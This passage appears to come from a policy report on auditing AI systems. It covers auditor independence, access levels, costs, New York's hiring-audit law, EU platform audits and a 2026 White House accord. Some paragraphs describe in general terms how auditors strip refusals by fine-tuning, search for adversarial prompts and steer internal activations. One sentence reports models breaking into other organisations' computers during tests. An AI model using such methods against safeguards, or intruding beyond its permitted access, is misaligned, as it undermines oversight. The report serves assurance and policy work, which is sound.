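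A more recent proposal makes the whole company the subject of the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the best-known product and misses a riskier model that staff use internally.
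- After the audit, the company changes a filter or connects a new tool, so the findings describe a product that no longer exists.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation and supply the pieces across several.
- The public product is well defended, but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

Auditing a whole company takes much longer than testing one model, and it makes the most sense for the few firms whose models could do the most damage. Brundage and his co-authors limit their scheme to developers of models no more than a year behind the best, and exclude companies that only deploy models built by others. The shop chain would therefore need an application audit from outside the scheme.

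### Who should do it

A company's own staff know the system best, but they tend to be lenient when they assess their own work. The usual alternative is to hire a firm. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the EU, calls this a second-party audit and notes that the big four accounting firms and specialist companies offer it. A hired firm gets access through its contract, but its client can choose a different firm next year. Other writers, including Brundage and colleagues, count such a firm as a third party as long as it is independent, so a customer who reads that a "third party" audited a product should still ask who hired the auditor.

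Public officials can audit companies without having to please a client. NIST has tested private companies' face recognition software since 2002, and Goodman notes that the tests revealed differences in accuracy by race and gender as well as overall error rates. Brundage and colleagues still want private organisations to do most audits of advanced AI, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that it is safer not to give one institution all the power over AI oversight. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably gain from a market for private audits. Their point about hiring is still fair, although Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a large technical team if it pays for one.

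Some of the most independent auditors are academics, campaigners and ordinary users who work uninvited. They can choose their own questions and publish whatever they find. NTIA cites a project that let users audit Perspective API, software that rates how toxic online comments are. People who receive abusive comments may notice mistakes that an engineer would miss.

Uninvited auditors can see only what the public sees, and a company can close their accounts. Goodman reports that even after a helpful Supreme Court ruling in 2021, researchers feared legal trouble for collecting data from websites without permission. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour, which would protect people from lawsuits and account bans if they test in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosing what they find.

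Independence rules for hired auditors are hard to write without excluding too many qualified people, partly because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that develop it. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members hold them if they disclose them. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A specialist firm with five equally large AI clients would get 20% of its fees from each, which is above that threshold, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

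### One claim, four kinds of access

An auditor's level of access matters at least as much as who the auditor is. NTIA distinguished "black box" audits, done without the company's help, from "white box" audits, done with substantial access to models and procedures. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms more exactly. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, and train it further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the results of the company's own tests.

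Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses requests for help with making nerve agents.

With documents alone, the auditor can check how the developer reached that conclusion. She might learn that staff sent the model 2,000 requests and that it refused 1,994, which would contradict a claim that it always refuses. She can also see who wrote the requests, whether they were all in English, and whether staff tested the version now on sale. If the records are good, she can report that the developer had reasonable grounds for its claim, but not that the model behaves as the records describe.

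Black-box access lets an auditor send her own requests to the model. She can reword them, translate them, or present them as scenes from a novel. One harmful answer disproves a claim that the model never gives them, though she may need a chemist to tell whether the answer would work. If she sends 1,000 independent requests and gets no harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% for requests like hers.

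The auditor can't tell whether the model declined the request or a separate filter blocked it before it reached the model. Casper and colleagues list this among the limits of black-box audits. The distinction matters because the developer's claim was about the model, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter. It doesn't matter to an ordinary customer, who gets the same result either way.

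An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model, which means to train it a little further, can test how easily its refusals can be removed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards. The auditor could train the model on fifty examples of obeying harmful requests about other subjects, so that the training itself teaches no chemistry, and then ask about nerve agents. If the model now gives accurate instructions, it already had the knowledge. The claim that it refuses may still be true of the product on sale, but it would stop being true if someone stole the weights or the developer let customers fine-tune the model. If the model still produces nonsense, she has some evidence that it lacks the knowledge, provided that she trained it competently.

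White-box access lets an auditor search for failures much more effectively. She can apply the mathematics of training to the request instead of the parameters, and estimate which changes of wording would make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting requests often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who searched this way on a model with public weights and then tried the results on the closed models.

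Instead of rewording the request, the auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly to see whether some nearby state produces the instructions. A model that still refuses has passed a harder test than any list of questions. This does not prove that the model can never produce them, because nobody can yet examine all of a large model's computation. But she could report that a strong, well-equipped search found no way around the refusal, which is much more than she could conclude from reading the developer's files.

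Casper and colleagues give too little attention to the case for stopping at black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it also shows how a system behaves in practice, works the same way on any type of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Black-box access is often enough to audit the hiring tool if the auditor also has applicants' data, because the legal question is who passes. The case is weaker for claims about what a model cannot be made to do, because a hostile user or someone who steals the model may have more than black-box access.

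Developers' main objection to deeper access is that an auditor might leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose software that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's computers without letting the auditor copy the parameters. Where that is too restrictive, the auditor could work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, so employees may be a bigger risk to trade secrets than auditors. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of such protected evaluation with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

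The Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4, told NTIA that internal evaluations are necessary when a developer can't easily or securely give outsiders enough access. It said the developer should then state publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests for them, and what it would do if it found them. In the nerve agent example, this would let outsiders see whether the developer had tried fine-tuning, though they would still have to trust its account of the result.

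### When to audit and who reads the report

Audits also involve a trade-off between testing a product before release and watching its real use afterwards. NTIA observed that an audit's timing affects which questions it can answer and whom it helps.

A single audit at either point soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of review to the speed of change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as a company's decision-making, once or twice a year, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes in the product. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on. The nerve agent report, for example, would name the version of the model and the filter settings, and a change to either would suspend the finding until someone had checked it again. This requires a rule on how large a change must be to trigger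 a review, or a company could avoid review by making many small changes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on such a rule.

Publishing the nerve agent audit in full would be a mistake, because readers would learn which wordings worked. Complete secrecy causes a different problem. Raji and colleagues warn in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that nondisclosure agreements can let the company decide which findings to share. For example, a company could commission four audits and announce only the most favorable one.

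Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators should get the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor has stated is fair. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor would record the company's objections. The report would also list what the auditor did not examine and why. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, which gives the company a reason to grant access. Financial auditors have similar rules.

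### What an audit costs and who pays

The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, which favoured compulsory accountability measures for highly capable AI, replied that the cost was small compared with the total cost of development and the technology's impact. The AI company Hugging Face said the money pays for technical and legal expertise, knowledge of the setting where people will use the system, the creation and labelling of test data, and computing power.

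Both estimates can be right, because developers differ widely in size. If a developer has spent $200 million on a model, a $500,000 audit adds 0.25% to the cost. For a startup with a yearly budget of $3 million, the same audit would use a sixth of that budget. The dispute is therefore a good reason to make audits smaller for smaller risks, but not to exempt the largest developers. Goodman also mentions ways to reduce the cost, such as shared standards, so that each auditor does not have to create her own, and tools that let auditors get answers to specific questions without receiving all the underlying data.

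Deciding who should pay is harder. The audited company usually pays, which Raji and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both consider dangerous, based on evidence from other industries. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if her fee doesn't depend on the result. Data & Society, a research institute, told NTIA that audits needed other sources of funding.

Insurers could pay auditors, since they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. A regulator could also pay them from a common fund, or an industry body could pay them through a levy on all developers. Each arrangement would make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. But insurers care mainly about harms that lead to claims, and a rejected job applicant who never learns that software scored her will not file one. Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular arrangement, because there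 was little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

### How far the comparison with accounting holds

In its press release, NTIA had likened AI audits to financial audits, which give investors confidence in a company's accounts. American financial auditing depends on institutions that took decades to build. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, registers and inspects audit firms and can punish them. Auditors can also be liable for false assurance. Managers sign their accounts first, so a financial audit is itself largely a check of the company's claims.

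AI auditing had few accepted standards in 2023. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that without them, the word "audit" did not convey how much work someone had done, what it covered, or how qualified they were. New standards were slow to arrive because the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop one. Existing standards were also expensive to read. Goodman's staff found that the ones commenters had cited cost more than $1,700 in total.

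Qualified auditors were scarce too. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, told NTIA that only a few individuals and organisations could audit the most advanced models. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independently evaluating such models.

The best early survey of the wider profession is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They found that the field had no common standards or even a clear definition of an audit, so outsiders could hardly verify a company's claim that its product had passed one. Their recommendations included compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of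 the key findings, and a formal way to evaluate auditors.

Institutions of this kind can be copied, given time and money. A second difference, in what auditors measure, will probably last longer. An accountant can check a company's cash balance with its bank, and the balance doesn't depend on how she words the question, whereas a chatbot's answer does. Accounts also describe a year that has ended, while people want to use an AI audit to predict how a product will behave next month with new users.

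Goodman therefore also looks at audits of companies' environmental and social performance, where standards vary widely. These auditors cannot measure some things, such as whether every distant supplier treats its workers well, so they check whether the company made a proper effort to find out. AI auditors can do the same where they cannot measure an outcome, but a company can make all the right efforts and still sell a bad product.

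Accounting also shows how audits can fail. Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed later, both had auditors. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" between the public, which believes that an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. The gap could be wider in AI, where few customers know what black-box access is.

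### Audit-washing

Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" in a 2023 article. It means using a weak audit to give a misleading impression of an AI system's characteristics, performance or risks. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, the hiring vendor might ask a firm to check whether men and women in one city passed at similar rates last spring. If they did, the vendor could put "independently audited for fairness" on its website. The statement would be accurate, but an employer elsewhere may take it to cover race, age and disability, and not ask about them.

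Three warning signs are fairly easy to spot:

- **The scope is narrow, and the advertisement is broader than the scope.** A limited audit is perfectly respectable if the company states the limits.
- **Nobody outside can find out the method.** Without it, a reader can't tell whether the auditor sent ten requests or ten thousand.
- **The client chose the auditor and could have chosen another.** Mozilla told NTIA that only the right incentives, enough independence and enough access could make audit-washing less likely.

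None of these signs proves that an audit is bad. A careful auditor may keep part of her method secret so that developers can't train their models to pass, and clients have chosen nearly every AI auditor so far. The signs are most worrying when all three occur together, because then only the auditor's conscience prevents an undeserved favourable result. Such an audit can leave people worse off than no audit if an employer relies on it and cancels its own checks.

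The auditing business may encourage this. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional audit firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital will shape the field. A firm that has to grow quickly will prefer a short checklist that junior staff can apply to a hundred clients. Such a checklist might be adequate for a simple hiring tool, but it would be useless for checking the nerve agent claim.

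### Proposals for the most advanced models

Brundage and colleagues try to fix the problem that PwC described, that the word "audit" says nothing about the work behind it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | $300,000–600,000 |
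| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, logs, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any internal decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

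The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible when they wrote. One of the first audits they place at level 1 is a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The evaluation organisation METR examined the company's methods and evidence. It also read an unredacted version of a related safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

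The levels would make it harder to pass off a three-week test as a full investigation. The proposal would also address the shortage of auditors with an accreditation programme, partly by training academics who already have the technical skills. Because auditors lack supervision, it would create a body modelled on the PCAOB that could inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has recommended standard terms for evaluators' contracts. Its standard, AEF-1, requires that payment not depend on the findings and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. Contracts in 2023 were mostly private and negotiated one at a time, so standard terms would reduce a developer's power to shop for a lenient auditor.

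The largest gap in 2023 was the lack of agreed audit criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI still has none that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer who sees "level 3" in an advertisement may well mistake it for a safety grade.

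At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value and can't detect intentional concealment. The paper notes that some other professions would not call this an audit, but includes it because it is better than self-assessment and companies can do it now. Level 1 is a sensible place to begin, but a developer that stays there for years could advertise annual audits even though they couldn't detect such concealment.

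## Making audits mandatory: the arguments and the first results

Before mid-2023, almost all AI audits happened because a company agreed to them or researchers did them uninvited. NTIA's commenters disagreed that year about whether the law should require audits, and both sides argued mainly from other industries because almost no one had experience with compulsory AI audits. That began to change in July 2023, when New York City started enforcing its law requiring audits of hiring software. The EU soon required audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them of the largest AI developers from 2028.

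### Why a company might not buy an audit

A vendor of hiring software will pay for an audit if it expects to gain from the result. If several large employers refuse to buy unaudited software, a $50,000 audit is an inexpensive way to win their business. But suppose the vendor's engineers suspect that women pass its screen at only 0.6 times the rate of men. An audit confirming this would scare off customers and give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The vendors with the worst tools therefore have the least reason to commission an audit, so voluntary audits will make the market look better than it is.

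An opponent of mandatory audits could reply that buyers can judge vendors by whether they publish audits voluntarily. If the best vendors publish, buyers will suspect the others, so the next-best vendors will publish too, until only the worst are left without an audit. This can work when a bad purchase hurts the buyer. But an employer suffers much less than the applicants its software wrongly rejects, and it may prefer not to know about them. An employer that has never calculated its pass rates has no damaging figure to hand over in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's law, draws on earlier research about organisations that avoid learning facts that could expose them to legal risk.

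Mandatory audits address this by making every competitor pay for the same check. They also give auditors steady work, which a new profession needs to train people and agree on methods.

### Three objections to compulsion

Opponents pointed out that AI auditing had few accepted standards. If a legislature orders audits before anyone has agreed on what they should cover, many companies will buy the cheapest one that satisfies the wording of the law. This was a fair description of 2023. But waiting for standards has a drawback too, because there is little reason to write them until someone needs them. In the 1930s, for example, American law began requiring listed companies to have their accounts audited, and the board that now writes the accounting rules was not set up until 1973.

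A second objection was the cost to small firms. Lawmakers can exempt firms below a certain size. This works fairly well for the most advanced models, since only rich companies can train them, but badly for hiring software, where a vendor with five employees might score a million applicants.

The hardest objection to answer in advance is that mandatory audits may give false comfort. A weak audit that a company buys for its own purposes can already mislead customers, and one that the law requires may also seem to have the government's approval. Whether this happens depends on how carefully lawmakers write the requirement and whether anyone enforces it.

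Goodman still came down on the side of compulsion for some high-risk systems, in certain cases both before release and regularly afterwards.

### Licensing

Licensing is a stronger measure than a compulsory audit because a company that needs a licence can't start selling its product until officials agree. A company that must have a yearly audit can usually keep selling while the auditor works, and perhaps after the auditor has criticised it.

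At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence if a developer broke safety standards. Microsoft published a similar plan that month, which would also have required licences for the large data centres that run such models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with an independent licensing body.

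Competition gives companies a respectable reason to ask that their own products require a licence. A developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a licence would hold both to the same rules. But large companies can also withstand delays that small ones can't. Suppose an application takes six months and costs $2 million. A developer spending $200 million on a model would barely notice the fee. A startup with enough money for 18 months would spend a third of that time waiting, and might never launch. Engine, the startup group, had this sort of problem in mind when it told NTIA that licensing would protect established firms.

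OpenAI and Microsoft answered this objection by proposing to license only the most capable models. Few startups train models of that size, and those that do have usually raised a lot of money. The objection is stronger for developers that publish their models' weights. They could not comply with a licence that required them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, because strangers would already have copies. Such a rule could remove a source of cheap competition for companies such as OpenAI, whatever their motives for supporting it.

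A licensing body also needs an agreed limit on risk more urgently than an auditor does. An auditor can report that a model broke into three out of ten practice networks and leave readers to judge, but a licensing official has to approve or reject the application. Without a limit in law, the official would have to approve nearly everything or rely on personal judgement, which lobbyists would soon try to influence. This was a good reason not to license models in 2023, though it might not remain one if testing standards improve. Congress has not created such a licence, and President Trump's 2026 order on testing advanced models expressly avoids one.

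### How New York City's law works

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, went through two drafts and two public hearings before publishing its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

Employers in New York City may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on employers, although most lease the software from vendors. A city can regulate employers within its borders much more easily than it can regulate a software company in another state.

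The required calculation is simple. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at the shop chain, and its tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio for women = 12% ÷ 20% = 0.60

The men's ratio is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

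This is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, which the tool would have met by selecting at least 160 women. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 may be able to show that its test measures something the job requires, and one with a ratio of 0.85 may still be breaking the law.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Under this law, the shop chain can publish its 0.60 and keep using the tool, but it cannot use an unaudited tool, even a perfectly fair one. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The city left it to applicants, lawyers and employers embarrassed by their results to act on the figures.

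Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would give the women an impact ratio of 1, meaning equality with the men. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and they are 28 men and 12 women, the women's chance of an interview is about 0.43 times the men's.

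The rules also give auditors and employers much freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city did not specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Employers may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose that choice.

### The search for audits

Wright and colleagues studied what an ordinary applicant could find out under the law. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list based largely on companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice about automated tools as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked everything the students had found.

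| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, and only 11 had posted both documents. Wright and colleagues rightly refuse to conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law.

An employer may have no audit on its website because it doesn't use such a tool, hasn't heard of the law, or is still looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit but kept the report private because its lawyers thought publication too risky. It may have emailed the notice, or posted the documents where the students didn't look. Most importantly, it may have decided that its software falls outside the law.

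The city's definition makes that decision easy to defend. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. If the shop chain says the score counts for 30% of its decision and an interview for 40%, it needs no audit. An outsider can't check those percentages, and a manager may not know how much the score influences her.

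Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or simply isn't covered by it. With help from Consumer Reports, they also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which might be a small success for the law or just a way to avoid an audit.

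The study has limits. Its sample leans towards employers that want graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that arrived afterwards. It also took place only a few months after enforcement began. But later searches did not find a large number of other audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports and could match audits to only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

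### What the published audits contained

The 44 reports covered 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or types of job. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386.

These results can both be true because they count different things. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low (nine in 386) and the ratios were independent, about half of the reports would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough check, because low ratios probably cluster in the worst tools. But it shows that a reader can describe similar evidence as "nearly all ratios were fine" or "half the audits raised a warning".

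Neither figure describes hiring software in general, because employers could choose not to publish. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, possibly most, tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took its report down. The archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though the employer might have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

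Employers had a financial reason not to publish bad audit results. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.60 would help a plaintiff bring one. An employer could therefore decide that breaking the audit law was safer than obeying it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving some protection to employers that publish a bad result and promptly correct the cause, but too much protection would leave rejected applicants without a remedy.

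Missing data also weakened the audits. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool had rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it had selected, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues made the worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high given that many readers will take the published ratios as exact.

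Some audits had little connection to actual hiring. An employer may rely on data pooled from other users of the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell whether any of it came from the employer that posted the audit. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records from real use, and in one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit of random scores would find no bias in almost any tool, because the scores don't come from the tool.

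The law nevertheless gave false comfort, as some critics had predicted. Early news coverage said that companies now had to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

### Who was checking the employers

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city as of their 2025 paper. The law relied on complaints from applicants, who often did not know about the software.

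New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. These were only potential violations because the state's auditors faced the same vague definition as everyone else, but the gap suggests that the city could have found much more with the law it had. A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which is when applicants most need help.

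The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The threat of federal enforcement based on the published ratios has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases that rely on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, the type of case an impact ratio supports. Applicants can still sue, but fewer officials are likely to read the audits.

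New York's experience is poor evidence against compulsory audits in general, because the city let employers decide whether the law covered them, kept no central register of audits and hardly looked for offenders. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. The agency could then at least see who had stopped reporting. Of the 25 reports the researchers found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

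### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU avoided the problem of scope by naming the companies that must be audited. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include handling reports of illegal content, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. The algorithms that choose what users see are an important part of the audit, but it also covers the rest of the company's conduct.

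The Act regulates auditors more closely than New York does. A firm can't audit a platform if it sold the platform other services on related subjects in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Its fee can't depend on the result. Platforms still choose their own auditors. For the first round, Google and Meta hired EY, one of the big four accounting firms; X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting; and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which also carried out many of the New York bias audits.

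Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms therefore received a negative opinion even though they had met most of their duties. A negative overall opinion doesn't show whether a platform had one minor failure or failed to meet many of its duties.

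Auditors could check specific duties much more reliably than duties on systemic risk. To check an advertising archive, an auditor can place or collect some advertisements and see whether they appear in it. There is no agreed measure of how much a platform should reduce the risk to elections, so auditors mostly examined whether the company had a reasonable procedure, partly by using benchmarks that the company itself had supplied. In some reports, they cautiously gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although readers had the most reason to be curious about those duties.

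Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021 that platforms might capture their auditors, since a few very large clients would choose and pay them. In 2024, the legal scholar Daphne Keller argued that platforms would turn decisions about speech into standard, countable steps because auditors can check those, even where a case needs careful judgement. Civil society groups complained in 2025 that the first risk assessments, which platforms published alongside the audits, contained too little data to show whether the companies' safeguards worked.

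The European audits have a large advantage over New York's because a bad result obliges the platform to respond. It has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so, and it must publish its answer. The Commission receives the full report and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading account verification, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But the Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, before the first audit reports came out, so the fine is weak evidence of how useful the audits were.

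### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

The extra year is useful because so few people can carry out audits. The law also avoids two of the problems described above. It applies to large developers, so the cost to small firms matters much less. It will also be harder for a famous AI company to deny building frontier models than it is for an employer to deny relying on a score. A greater danger is that Congress might override the law before the first audit.

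The federal government has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a very short document headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That summer, several developers had admitted that their models got into other organisations' computers during tests. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made safety promises to President Biden in 2023, did not sign.

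Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. The companies agree to four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that prevent unintended hacking
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
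- an "independent external auditor or evaluator"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

This is more definite than the promises of 2023, which, as O'Brien and Miller noted at the time, called for some outside oversight without settling who would do the auditing. The wording of the third layer still leaves a large gap, because the auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer decides to check 1% of its AI agents' sessions for attempts to enter other companies' systems. An auditor who confirms that it checks 1% has done the job correctly, even though nobody checks the other 99%. A good auditor might mention this, but the accord does not require her to say whether the controls are adequate.

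The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out in full:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for its own controls |
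| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a board committee that will check compliance |

Each company will therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards. That could help if the auditor gets to criticise a draft. No auditor has a deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

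Companies that miss these dates face no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse models, but he did not mention the FTC, which could probably treat a false claim about an audit as deception.

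Opinions of the accord vary less than expected. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

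### What happens after a bad audit

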